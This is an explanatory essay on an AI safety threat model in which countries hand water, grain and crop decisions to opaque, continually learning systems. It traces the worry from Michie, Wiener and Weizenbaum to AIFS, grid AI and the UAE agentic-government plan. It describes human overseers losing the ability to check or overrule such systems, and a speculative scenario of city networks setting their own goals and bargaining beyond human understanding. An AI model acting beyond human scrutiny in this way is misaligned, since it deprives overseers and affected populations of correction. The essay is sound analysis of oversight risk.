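# Handing planetary resource decisions to learning systems that people cannot inspect

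## What kind of delegation is meant?

Governments have long used computer models to help decide how much water a dam should release, how much grain a state should store and how many fish its boats may catch. In one AI safety threat model (an account of how a particular harm could come about), societies come to rely for such decisions on systems that form their own picture of the Earth from data, keep revising it while in use, and arrive at their advice in ways nobody can follow. The worry is that such a system goes wrong when people can no longer notice the error or manage without the system.

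As an example, suppose fifteen countries subscribe to a system called the adviser. Every Monday it recommends how much water each of their large dams should release, how much grain each country should buy for its reserves or sell from them, and which crops farmers should plant in which districts. It draws on river gauges, satellite images, harvest reports and market prices, and updates itself every Sunday night on the week's data. Nobody has built the adviser, though public agencies already use some of its parts. Suppose also that it works well, so that in its first ten years reservoirs run dry less often and grain prices swing less. If it worked badly from the start, the countries would drop it and there would be little to fear.

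The threat model needs four conditions to hold at once, and the adviser meets them all. The first is that the stakes are high and some of the losses are permanent. A survival-critical decision is one whose failure could deprive large populations of water, food, energy or a habitable climate. Many automated systems cause expensive damage that falls far short of this. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, describes flash crashes in which trading algorithms lost billions of dollars within minutes, and notes that market managers with adequate logs of the trades can often repair the damage. But a log of dam releases cannot bring back a missed planting season or a fish stock that has passed a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a natural system shifts into a different state and may stay there.

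The adviser also formed its own model of the world. In the older practice, scientists built the model. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from the Tallapoosa River in the south-eastern United States. For nearly a decade, the United States Geological Survey adjusted the flow below a hydropower dam there, watched how the river responded and updated a model each year. To keep the calculations manageable, the scientists reduced the river to three possible states and four possible flow regimes. The model was crude, and Chapman and colleagues suspect that it lost much of what the monitoring had picked up. But an angler or a biologist could read the list of states and flow regimes and object that something was missing. They could not do this with the adviser, which has no such list.

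The adviser is also updated every week. Researchers who train learning systems usually separate a training phase, in which the system adjusts its strategy, from a later phase in which it acts without adjusting anything. Chapman and colleagues liken the later phase to the caution that environmental managers generally prefer when the stakes are high. Because the adviser never leaves the training phase, a test it passed in March covered only the version in use at that time.

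The last condition is that people cannot follow the reasoning. In a dry spring, the adviser recommends draining a third of a reservoir, and the best hydrologists in the fifteen countries cannot work out why, even with access to every file.

If any one of these conditions is absent, a familiar remedy is available. When losses are small and reversible, people can learn from their mistakes. They can test a system that has stopped learning for as long as they like, and they can challenge equations that somebody wrote down or reasoning that they can read. None of these remedies is perfect. The United States Fish and Wildlife Service has set duck-hunting quotas with a regularly updated population model since 1995. That model omits climate change, which now limits how far anyone can rely on it, but people know what it omits.

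### Networks, parameters and training

Most learning systems that people cannot inspect are neural networks. A neural network takes in numbers, such as last week's river levels, and puts them through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. At each step it multiplies the numbers by stored numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple rule (such as turning every negative total into zero) and passes the new numbers on. The last step produces a forecast or a recommendation. The stored numbers are the network's parameters, or weights, and a large network has billions of them.

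Nobody types the parameters in. Training sets them. A program compares the network's output with what actually happened, calculates for each parameter which small change would have reduced the error, and makes that change:

new parameter = old parameter − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that parameter)

The program repeats this over millions of examples. When the examples are measurements of rivers, weather, crops or oceans, the result is a learned model of the Earth. Its rules come from fitting data, whereas a conventional climate model has physical equations that scientists wrote down. Continual learning means that the system's parameters, or a store of knowledge it consults, keep changing after the system enters service.

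In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards instead of known answers. It tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and training strengthens whatever led to a higher score. Chapman and colleagues see promise in a "model-free" version for rivers and harvests, because it can handle far more than three states and four actions. This version learns directly which actions score well in each situation, without predicting what the river will do next. A system trained this way might therefore recommend an action without a forecast that a hydrologist could check against the gauges.

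*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity in a trained network. Prediction opacity is the difficulty of understanding why a given input leads to a given output. Learning opacity is the difficulty of understanding how training produced the network. Users of a network that never changes mostly care about prediction opacity. The adviser's users face both, since they would like to know why it recommends emptying the reservoir and also why it recommended keeping the same reservoir full a week ago.

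### How advice turns into a decision

Delegation here means letting a system's output settle a decision, either because the system has formal authority or because people no longer depart from its recommendations. Four levels are enough to describe it.

- Information. The adviser reports that the snow upstream is thin. Officials work out what to do about it.
- Advice. The adviser recommends releasing 900 cubic metres of water per second. Officials choose.
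- Decision unless a person objects. The gates open at noon on Tuesday if no official has stopped them.
- Direct control. The adviser moves the gates, and officials read about it afterwards.

Other scales are finer. Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-step ladder in 1978. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later pointed out that a machine can take over gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each to a different degree (summarised in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, 2026). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user, from operator down to observer. The coarse scale is enough for the adviser, because the step that matters most happens without any change in the formal level.

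It happens at the level of advice. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) offers a formula that helps to show how. An organisation that receives a machine's recommendation and also has an independently validated one of its own can blend the two:

action taken = α × (machine's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation)

The weight α runs from 0, where the organisation ignores the machine, to 1, where it delegates fully. If the adviser recommends releasing 900 cubic metres per second, the water ministry's own hydrologists recommend 600, and α is one half, the ministry releases 750. Suppose the adviser then beats the hydrologists nearly every season for ten years. The ministry stops replacing hydrologists who retire, and one spring nobody produces a second figure. The law still describes the adviser's output as advice, and a minister still signs the order, but the formula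 has no second recommendation to weigh, so the adviser's 900 is the only figure the minister can sign.

The ministry has days to think, whereas an airbag has to fire before anyone can. But the ministry has nothing to base a judgment on. Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that if government by algorithm relies on factors too complex for people to understand, those who remain "in the loop" may be in no position to second-guess it. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) gives an unflattering picture of the result, in which isolated workers in rows of cubicles click "approve" and keep only formal control.

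In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether producing a score that someone else acts on counts as making a decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that its business partners took the decisions. On the facts before the court, though, a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. The court held that producing a score is itself a decision where the score "plays a determining role". Otherwise, it reasoned, the agency would owe nobody an explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank would owe one it could not give, since it generally does not know how the score was produced. The ruling interprets a data-protection law about decisions on individual people, so it would not govern dam releases. But its reasoning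 also applies to the water ministry, which, like the bank, would be acting on a result it could not explain.

Shneiderman thinks the whole idea of levels is a mistake. Ladders like the one from 1978 imply that every gain in automation takes away some human control, but he replies that good design can provide plenty of both, as when a surgical robot lets a surgeon cut more precisely. He would aim for high control and high automation above all where tasks are complex and poorly understood, as managing a river basin surely is. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that developers can choose how much autonomy to give a system however capable it is, for instance by making it consult its user before every action. This is good advice for designers, but it helps the ministry less, because a designer can make the adviser consult an official but cannot ensure that the official has anything to say.

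### Secrecy, size and unfamiliar concepts

"Nobody can follow it" may be true of a system for quite different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

One reason people cannot inspect a system is secrecy. According to the CJEU's judgment, SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. Disclosure fully solves this problem, at least for people with the training to understand what is disclosed. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn that such secrecy often serves a system's operators more than the public, and would not take trade secrecy claims at face value.

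Another reason people cannot inspect these systems is their size. A schoolchild could do any one of the multiplications inside a network, but there are billions of them and they depend on one another. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that people who are competent to understand a machine in principle may still fail in practice, because nobody can work through that many connections. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, used the term "human window" for the range of computation and memory within which people can follow a program. Disclosure alone doesn't solve this problem, but it gives researchers something to examine, and better tools or a good summary may help them understand it.

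The source of opacity that is hardest to remove is that a network's concepts may not match any that people have. Training favors whatever combination of inputs reduces the error, whether or not it corresponds to a familiar idea. Suppose that one quantity inside the adviser predicts harvests very well, and that it rises with soil moisture in one region, falls with freight prices in another and depends a little on the season. Hydrologists can read its value to ten decimal places and still have no word for what it measures. Publishing every parameter would not help them understand it. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) similarly distinguishes complexity that courts can deal with by calling experts from a "natural" opacity inherent in some deep learning methods.

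A system is inscrutable, then, when competent people with full access to it still cannot follow why it gives its answer; secrecy alone does not make it so. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats opacity as intrinsic to large networks, so that even full access to the weights may not reveal what caused a given output. Cofone and Strandburg think that writers on the subject often overstate technical opacity, since owners can disclose a good deal about even the most opaque algorithm. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Cofone and Strandburg have in mind facts about a system, such as the character of its training data, its main design choices and the pattern of its errors. The adviser's operator could publish all of that, and the fifteen countries might learn that its harvest forecasts are wrong more often in drylands than elsewhere. That would be useful to know, but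 it would not explain why the adviser recommends emptying the reservoir this week.

United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* acknowledges that human institutions are also hard to see into, but argues that people can at least question a flawed human judgment, appeal against it and, with persistence, overturn it. This is slightly generous to institutions, since an appeal against a river authority's decision can easily take longer than the drought it concerns. Still, the authority's officials can testify in court and give reasons, which a lawyer can test.

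### What counts as planetary

A decision is planetary in scale when its effects reach a large part of humanity, well beyond the territory of whoever makes it. Some decisions qualify on physical grounds. Cooling the atmosphere by reflecting sunlight, for example, would affect everyone because everyone shares the atmosphere. Others qualify through trade, as when several large exporters hold back grain in the same month and importers on other continents go short. Advice on most of a continent's large dams also qualifies, but a decision about a single dam does not, however many people live below it.

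That last case can arise in two ways. A single system can serve everybody, as the adviser does, or each country can run its own system, with its own staff and contract, that suppliers have built on the same trained network. The second arrangement is safer in some respects, since each country can switch off its own copy, but the copies share their blind spots. Suppose ten advisers each have a one-in-twenty chance of badly misjudging a given monsoon. If their errors were independent, the chance of all ten failing together would be about one in ten trillion. If they are copies of one network reading the same satellite data, it could be close to one in twenty. The chance for real systems would fall somewhere between these figures.

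The second arrangement may also be more likely. Chapman and colleagues point out that governments run most of today's environmental decision algorithms themselves, and that the expertise and computing power required for deep reinforcement learning could shift the work to a few large technology companies. Fifteen ministries that each sought an adviser might well end up with the same two or three suppliers. With continual learning, each copy would then keep adjusting to its own country's data. After a few years, nobody could say how much the copies still had in common, or whether a repair that worked on one would work on the rest.

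## Where does the warning come from, and does its argument hold?

The worry about systems like the adviser is nearly as old as programs that learn. Its fullest early statement is probably the third chapter of *The Creative Computer*, a book for general readers by Michie and Johnston (1984). They expected machines to discover knowledge that people had missed, and they expected that knowledge to eventually bring hunger, poverty and disease under control. They also thought that a capable machine would need an internal model of its world that it revised with experience, which comes close to describing the adviser. They feared that engineers would build such machines in a way nobody could understand, while society came to depend on computers for nuclear power, missile warning and finance.

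### Thompson's chess table

The warning's main example is a chess program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented at a computing conference in Toronto in 1977. It played only one ending, king and queen against king and rook. With best play, the side with the queen wins from all but a few starting positions, and a chess master playing that side can ordinarily beat anyone.

Thompson had a computer work out the best move in every possible position, about four million of them, rather than giving the program advice about how to play. Such a calculation works backwards from positions where the game is already decided. It finds the positions one move earlier that lead to them, and repeats this step until none are left. The results went into a table, where each entry amounts to "if the pieces stand here, move this one there". During a game the program looked up the position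 and played the move listed. When it had the rook, it played whichever move put off defeat the longest.

Thompson invited two International Masters at the conference to win with the queen. They were Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the champion of Canada. They tried many times and failed, although every position they faced was winning. Chess players learn to keep the king and rook together in this ending, because the king protects the rook from the queen. The program repeatedly separated them, because the table held narrow lines of play that made the separation safe for a little longer.

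Berliner and Day wanted to know what the program's strategy was, and nobody could tell them. Thompson knew exactly how he had made the table and could have read out any entry, but that would not have told the two masters why the rook should leave its king in this particular position. The table contained four million correct moves but no plan, threat or aim, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, that would explain them.

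Michie and Johnston expected engineers to build such tables for much more than chess, because computer memory was getting cheaper so quickly. The method is tempting whenever a problem is hard to solve directly but easy to work in reverse. A schoolchild who finds square roots difficult could square every number she is likely to need, list the results in order and look up her roots there. Michie and Johnston thought tables of facts would do little harm. A chemist whose table matches a reading to a compound without explaining why might even be prompted to work out a theory. They were more afraid of tables of actions. If an air traffic system suddenly sends flights from the East Coast to Dallas, its supervisors must decide whether it has broken down or has found a sound but puzzling solution, like separating king and rook in chess, and they can't tell which from the outside.

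### The human window

Other programs are hard to follow because their full reasoning is too long to read. A look-ahead program works out its possible moves, the replies to each, and so on, then picks the branch with the best outcome. It needs little memory but a lot of calculation. It can print every step, but there may be a hundred million of them, which would take more than three years to read at one a second. Michie and Johnston compared this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, when between 100 and 200 alarms went off in the first few minutes. They wrote that the operators made more mistakes because they had so much information.

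They put both kinds of program on one scale, with look-up programs, which store nearly everything and calculate almost nothing, at one end and look-ahead programs at the other. The human window is a narrow band between them, where the memory and calculation required are within human capacity. By their figures, the brain makes only about 18 elementary discriminations a second during intellectual work and has room for only seven items in short-term memory. Weak and powerful programs can occur anywhere on the scale.

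To fit the window, a program has to hold its knowledge in concepts that people already use. A friendlier screen is not enough. Michie and Johnston compared relying on one to handing out strong telescopes in Dover to people who want to see the Eiffel Tower, which is hidden by the curve of the Earth. They thought the expert systems of the day had made a start. An expert system applies if-then rules that its builders have drawn from human specialists. Mycin, an expert system that diagnosed infections, could therefore tell a doctor who asked how it had reached a conclusion. Another program, for acute abdominal pain, could explain nothing, so doctors used it only because their superiors pressed them to. Michie and Johnston accepted that building for the window would reduce performance somewhat, which is itself disputed, and thought the loss worthwhile because machines were getting cheaper and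 people were not.

### Cities that bargain over water

The passage that comes closest to the adviser takes up barely a page, under the heading "The inscrutable planet". It begins with the ordinary computers that run a city's utilities, hospitals, banks and traffic. These start to exchange data for routine reasons, such as rerouting refuse lorries around roadworks. In this scenario, such networks might be smarter than people at most tasks by 2010. Eventually they might set their own goals and bargain with the networks of other cities. For example, one city might want something done about its water supply, which another city's control system can make cheap or expensive. In return, the first city might send its Saturday football crowds by a different route. By then nobody understands even the documentation. By 2500 or 3000, people might be living in the crannies of automated cities like fleas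 on a dog.

The cities in this story keep adding useful connections, though nobody decides to hand over a city and no machine sets out to harm anyone. To prevent such an outcome, Michie and Johnston demanded that a system's decisions be "not only scrutable but refutable". A decision is scrutable if people can see how the system reached it, and refutable if they can also show that it is wrong. An officer whose computer reports twenty incoming Russian missiles must be able to ask what the warning is based on before he acts. American forces had received three false alerts of a Soviet attack within eight months in 1979 and 1980.

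The chapter closes by suggesting that society might in future refuse to certify any computer system on which large numbers of people depend "if its strategies are hidden in clouds of impenetrable complexity". Society already certifies vehicles as roadworthy and has begun to care about their noise and fumes as well. The chapter allows exceptions, such as a program that schedules a job better than a project director can, which the director has no need to look inside. It gives two separate reasons for insisting that people be able to inspect a system, and both would apply to the adviser: the problem is too hard for either people or machines alone, or lives or the management of the economy depend on the answer.

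### Wiener and Weizenbaum

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had given the warning a generation earlier. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from programs that learned to play checkers. These programs used past games to adjust how much weight they gave to different features of the board, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener granted that people might, in principle, eventually understand any machine they built. This did little to reassure him, because they might understand it only after it had finished its work, or generations afterwards.

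Wiener also saw that anyone who wants to stop a machine needs information as well as a switch. A patient with ataxia may fall despite having healthy muscles, because he cannot sense where his limbs are. The owner of a factory programmed to maximize bottle production may likewise go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener argued that if people cannot step in effectively, they must be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. A machine that learned war from badly scored war games might achieve a victory under their scoring rules even as the country was lost.

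In 1972, Michie brought ten men, most of them AI researchers, to a villa on Lake Como to discuss the dangers of their work. Powell (2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*. The group's list of risks included losing control because people could not understand complex systems, and "autonomous urban control networks" that disregard human values. The idea behind the bargaining cities was therefore at least twelve years old when the book came out. The group called for no action. One participant, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, expected AI itself to help people understand the consequences of different policies.

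One of the papers Michie chose for the meeting was by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) did not object to every program that outdid its users. Mathlab, for example, contained more applied mathematics than many mathematicians knew, but it rested on explicit theories, so anyone who rejected one of its results was, programming errors aside, disputing a particular piece of mathematics. Weizenbaum was worried about the programs on which governments and armed forces relied, many of which were patchworks of techniques that programmers had strung together until they worked. Someone who doubted one of those programs had no theory to dispute, and he concluded that responsibility had "altogether evaporated". Rosenberg (1980) wrote in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis Weizenbaum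 supervised, that users of such a system must in practice either do the computer's work themselves or accept its output uncritically.

Weizenbaum later gave incomprehensible programs their own chapter in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). According to a University of St Andrews lecture slide, *What computers shouldn’t do*, he wanted to keep computers away from many decisions, including law cases and battlefield planning, especially because nobody can comprehend large AI programs. He also argued, in a passage that Edge reproduces, that a computer becomes indispensable to any structure once people have integrated it thoroughly enough. Michie and Johnston's argument depends on a claim like this, because a city can tolerate an opaque system as long as it can switch the system off.

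Michie reviewed the book and accused Weizenbaum of demagogy. The two then argued on British television in 1984. Tebbutt (1984), in *Good Data Going Bad*, found the programme dreadful, with Michie looking smug and Weizenbaum defeated. Powell thinks they had more in common than this suggests, since both were troubled by programs that nobody understood. But they disagreed about the remedy. Michie regarded opacity as a design fault and wanted machines that could explain their reasoning. Weizenbaum thought some tasks were unsuitable for computers, however well engineers built the machines. He wrote in the 1976 book that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom" (quoted in The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*). In 1972 he had complained that technologists ask what electronic wizardry will make a system safe, when a simple man would ask whether anyone needs the system.

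Suppose the adviser could explain, in terms every hydrologist accepted, that draining a reservoir would destroy one harvest upstream but save a larger one downstream. This would satisfy Michie, because people could check the forecast and reject it if it was wrong. Weizenbaum could still ask why a computer should choose which farmers lose their harvest. His objection would apply even to a perfectly transparent adviser, so it is an argument against delegation in general. The threat model depends on Michie's point that people will miss errors in reasoning they cannot follow.

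### Failed predictions

Michie and Johnston had little doubt that if engineers carried on as they were, the computers of the 1990s would become unusable and cause a crisis in society. Engineers largely did carry on, but the crisis did not come. People used far more computers in the 1990s than before, and most had no idea how they worked.

The argument for the forecast was weak. It relied on the claim that people's comprehension had begun to fall relative to the complexity of their surroundings during the previous decade. It included no way to measure comprehension or complexity, and it treated the economic stagnation of the time as a symptom of this decline.

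The cases they cite also prove less than they thought. At Three Mile Island a small valve stuck and operators were swamped with signals, but investigators later worked out what had happened. When a Dutch steel company automated a mill in 1975, output fell because operators who did not understand the control programs, and could no longer see the steel, stood back and intervened too late. Consultants found the cause and recommended better displays. Both cases are good evidence that confused people step in late, but neither system was inscrutable, since competent people with enough time could understand it.

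Rosenberg had been more careful on this point. She wrote that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose. An airline's booking system can be clear to the clerks who use it and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. This probably helps explain why the 1990s went as well as they did. Hardly anyone understood a whole system, but most parts had somebody who understood them. With a large neural network, there may be nobody who understands even the parts.

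Michie and Johnston's favoured remedy did no better than their forecast. Powell recounts that after the 1970s researchers largely abandoned the symbolic approach, which includes expert systems, for neural networks. She adds that the harms on the 1972 list gradually came about through methods the group had not considered. *The Creative Computer* itself describes some drawbacks of expert systems. Building one took a valuable specialist's time, often much more than he expected, and its builders could not simply replace its rules with those of another subject. Michie and Johnston therefore wanted machines to learn rules from examples. Machines did learn from examples, but mostly they learned billions of parameters instead of rules a person could read.

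This defeat counts against the authors' belief that engineers would have to model computers on the human mind. It also supports their claim that economic pressure favours whatever performs best, whether or not anyone can understand it. They had said that the "ultra-clever" machine, tuned in this way, would become a danger sooner than the ultra-intelligent one that other writers feared.

The idea of the human window also needs some revision. The original scale was based on the assumption that a program can use less memory by calculating more, or the reverse. A large neural network needs a great deal of both, so it doesn't fit on the scale, but it is still outside the window.

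### The premises that survive

Berliner and Day's experience remains good evidence for the central premise, that people who cannot follow a system cannot tell its mistakes from its surprising good moves. They were experts and saw every move, yet correct play looked to them like a beginner's error. The evidence does not depend on any forecast about the 1990s, or on whether the program uses a table or a neural network.

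However, the table's moves were right, a point Michie and Johnston did not discuss. A master who took over the rook's side and kept king and rook together would often have lost sooner. People who can overrule a system they do not understand will sometimes replace a good decision with a familiar one, and a ministry that overruled the adviser whenever its advice looked odd might well end up with less water in its reservoirs.

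But people could trust the table because the rules of chess are complete and never change, and the calculation had covered every position, so another programmer could repeat it and compare the results. They would have no such reason to trust the adviser. Wiener set aside games with a complete theory, such as tick-tack-toe, and pointed out that war and business have no such theory. Rivers and grain markets have none either. Nobody can list every state of a monsoon and calculate backwards from the end, so when the adviser recommends something that every hydrologist thinks is wrong, there is no proof to settle the matter.

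Wiener's point about time also holds, though he was thinking mainly of machines that act faster than people can react. The ministry's few days are long enough to stop a release but may be too short to find out whether stopping it is wise. If the hydrologists need a month to find out, their criticism will come too late, as Wiener feared. Tebbutt had a similar doubt about Michie's remedy, remarking that systems able to explain themselves would be an improvement provided they were allowed the time to do it.

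The premise of dependence had the least evidence. Weizenbaum had pointed to programs on which governments and armed forces already relied, but none of these writers showed that a city or country had given control of its water or food to a system it could not understand. Michie and Johnston acknowledged this in 1984, writing that computers were still little used at the more complex and responsible levels of human affairs.

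## How much has been handed over so far, and why?

Computers have moved closer to making decisions that carry responsibility since Michie and Johnston wrote. As of late 2026, learning systems produce part of the official global weather forecast, monitor power lines, predict electricity demand and renew business licences. In the documented cases, though, people still decide how much water to release, how many fish to catch and when to declare a famine.

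### Weather forecasts

Decisions about harvests and dams often start from a weather forecast. For decades, forecasting centres have calculated these forecasts from physical equations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, now also runs a learned model called AIFS alongside its physical one. According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the centre tested the model four times a day from October 2023 and put it into regular service in February 2025. That July, ECMWF (2025) added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time to show the range of possible weather. The current release, from May 2026, forecasts up to 15 days ahead. It also forecasts ocean waves, and ECMWF (2026) reports that its wave forecasts several days ahead are substantially better than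 the physical model's.

All of this is information, in the sense used for the adviser. A national forecaster can compare the learned forecast with the physical one and decide which to trust. A dam operator who reads that heavy rain is coming still has to decide whether to open the gates.

AIFS does not learn while in service. ECMWF trains and tests each version, then runs it until the next one is ready. In August 2025 it released version 1.1 to correct a problem with rain and snow forecasts, and it tentatively scheduled version 3 for the last quarter of 2026. Each version stays the same for months, and ECMWF publishes it for anyone to download, so outsiders can test the model in use. They could not do this with the adviser, which changes every Sunday night.

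The learned model also still depends on the physical one. Each AIFS forecast starts from the physical system's analysis, its best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. When the centre prepared a major upgrade of the physical system for 2026, Clare, Hahner and colleagues found in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that starting the existing AIFS from the new analysis increased its errors in air temperature near the ground by up to 20%. They trained AIFS further on sample data from the upgraded system, which removed the problem except for a small loss of accuracy in the Arctic. The engineers caught the problem before release because they ran both systems and knew what had changed.

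The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American weather agency, deployed its own learned global weather models in December 2025 and describes their output as guidance for forecasters. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that, in early results, a set of learned forecasts stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than the older physical set. A hybrid of the two sets consistently did better than either alone. This gives the agency a practical reason to keep the physical model, apart from any worry about opacity.

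Forecasts up to two weeks ahead help an operator prepare for a flood but are less useful to a farmer choosing a crop, so ECMWF is extending the method to longer periods. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead, which are still experimental.

### Electricity grids

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from second to second, so there is more pressure to let machines act. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict swings in supply and demand. Other programs work on the customer's side. One adjusts heating and cooling in large buildings, and another might wait until evening to switch on a washing machine. These programs control equipment directly, but each controls very little.

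It is harder to say how common such systems are on the grid itself. T&D World's *Deloitte* summarises an April 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of executives at 60 American utilities. All the utilities were piloting or deploying traditional AI, and 38% were doing the same with agentic AI, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. Since a trial in one office counts the same as a system that runs a network, these figures are weak evidence of how much utilities have delegated to AI. The most mature uses were inspecting equipment, finding faults early and managing outages.

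Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) are more worried in *Load-Bearing*, a December study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They find that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, and that critical infrastructure is adopting it faster than anyone can guard against the risks. They see a repeat of the 1990s, when utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet, which has exposed them to cyber threats ever since. They think the stakes are higher this time, since a model failure at a bank might cause a needless fraud alert, while a control system failure at a water utility might leave the pipes dry.

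They also expect AI to gradually replace workers, which would leave people fewer chances to step in or return to the old way. This is a forecast, but the ministry in the example lost its hydrologists in the same way. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited a risk in "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Pendleton and his co-authors add that AI also depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore disable software that operators need to restore the power.

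But a system can become essential without making any decisions. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists the uses of AI in the machinery of critical infrastructure as monitoring, predicting when equipment needs maintenance, and supporting decisions. An operator may be unable to work without such a tool and still make the decisions herself. The important questions are whether she could tell that the tool was wrong and what she could do without it.

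### Water, food and fish

Water utilities seem to be at an earlier stage. In September 2026, six specialists wrote in Water Online's *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector* that utilities were still asking what they should do with generative AI, the kind that writes text and computer code. They also mentioned growing concern about connecting such programs to critical infrastructure. A utility could use other kinds of AI, such as a learned forecast of demand, without using generative AI.

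The Tallapoosa is an example of the older practice for river flows, in which scientists build the model themselves. European fisheries are managed similarly. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) estimates fish stocks with models whose equations scientists wrote, and advises governments on how much their boats can safely catch. Ministers then set the limits, and have often set them above the scientific advice.

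Hunger warnings rely even more on people. Governments and aid agencies use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-step scale from minimal food insecurity to famine. Analysts from different organisations jointly review surveys, prices and harvests and agree on a rating.

| Resource | Example | Level of delegation | Who can depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | ECMWF's AIFS, a learned forecast | Information | National forecasters, and anyone who uses the forecast |
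| Electricity | Learned forecasts of supply and demand | Information | Grid operators |
| Heating and cooling | Automatic control of large buildings | Direct control, one building at a time | The building's managers |
| Rivers | The Tallapoosa model, which scientists built | Advice | River managers |
| Fisheries | ICES stock models, which scientists built | Advice | Ministers |
| Hunger warnings | IPC ratings | None, since analysts agree on the rating | The analysts, and governments that act on the rating |

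None of these systems allocates a resource for the whole planet. AIFS covers the planet but allocates nothing. A heating controller allocates energy without anyone's approval, but only inside one building. The adviser would cover the planet as AIFS does, influence dams and grain reserves in fifteen countries, and keep learning while in use.

The table shows only formal arrangements, so it may understate how much people have handed over. Finding out would require a record of how often operators depart from the forecasts they receive, and what happens when they do.

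### The UAE's plan for government by agents

The United Arab Emirates has gone much further in its stated aims. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors and services would move to agentic AI within two years. The official statement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". AI is to be an "executive partner" that supports decisions, evaluates results and introduces improvements in real time. The government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they make the change.

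The results so far are more modest. At the end of October, the state news agency WAM published a survey of progress, *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026). Abu Dhabi automatically renews certain licences and medical appointments, and in July Ajman used agentic AI to renew a trade licence, which it called a first for the country. Dubai's electricity and water authority had converted 16 of its 21 services in less than 90 days. Thirteen of these reconcile payments, two respond to technical reports, and one activates electricity and water supplies. None of the 16 concerns how much water the city draws or who goes without in a shortage.

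These examples also come from individual emirates, while the 50% target applies to the federal government. At the federal level, WAM mentions a training programme for 80,000 employees, as well as assistants for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The wording of the target had softened by late November. WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026) refers to models "supported by Agentic AI", which could describe an official who uses an AI assistant and makes every decision herself.

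The government has also set limits. In Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, AI minister Omar Al Olama says that every federal agent must connect to a central system that logs its actions, and that people and other AI systems audit the logs. His government reviewed all its services and excluded about 30% because the consequences of a mistake would be too serious. He also called any effect on a person's livelihood "a red line", and said that the institution that deploys an agent is responsible for any harm it causes citizens.

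Taken literally, the red line would rule out almost everything the adviser does, since releasing water from a reservoir affects the livelihood of every farmer downstream. But officials have to decide which services cross it. The government is judging their ministers on speed, so a minister who is short of the target has a reason to find that a borderline service affects nobody's livelihood.

Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, Slovenia's former digital minister, called the plan reckless the month it came out. They point to earlier failures in the Netherlands, where a self-learning system wrongly accused about 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and in Australia, where an automated scheme pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for debts that were largely unlawful. They argue that a caseworker's mistake harms one person, while an agent's can harm thousands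 before anyone notices. They also warn that governments give up human oversight through a series of procurement decisions rather than a single deliberate choice.

These examples are about benefits, so they are not direct evidence about dams or grain. But in both countries the people harmed knew at once that something was wrong, because they received demands for money they did not owe, and it still took years to stop the schemes. A farmer who loses a harvest because of a bad water release may never learn that a better option existed, so the adviser's errors could last longer.

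### The case for handing over more

Speed is the advantage with the most evidence behind it. Neil Jacobs, NOAA's administrator, says that learned weather models deliver forecasts faster and with much less computing power. On a power grid, automatic systems help by acting within seconds. RAND's researchers simulated a single bitterly cold week in Europe and found that automatic control of heating and cooling in buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. In the same simulation, shifting demand to other times of day improved reserves but barely changed prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

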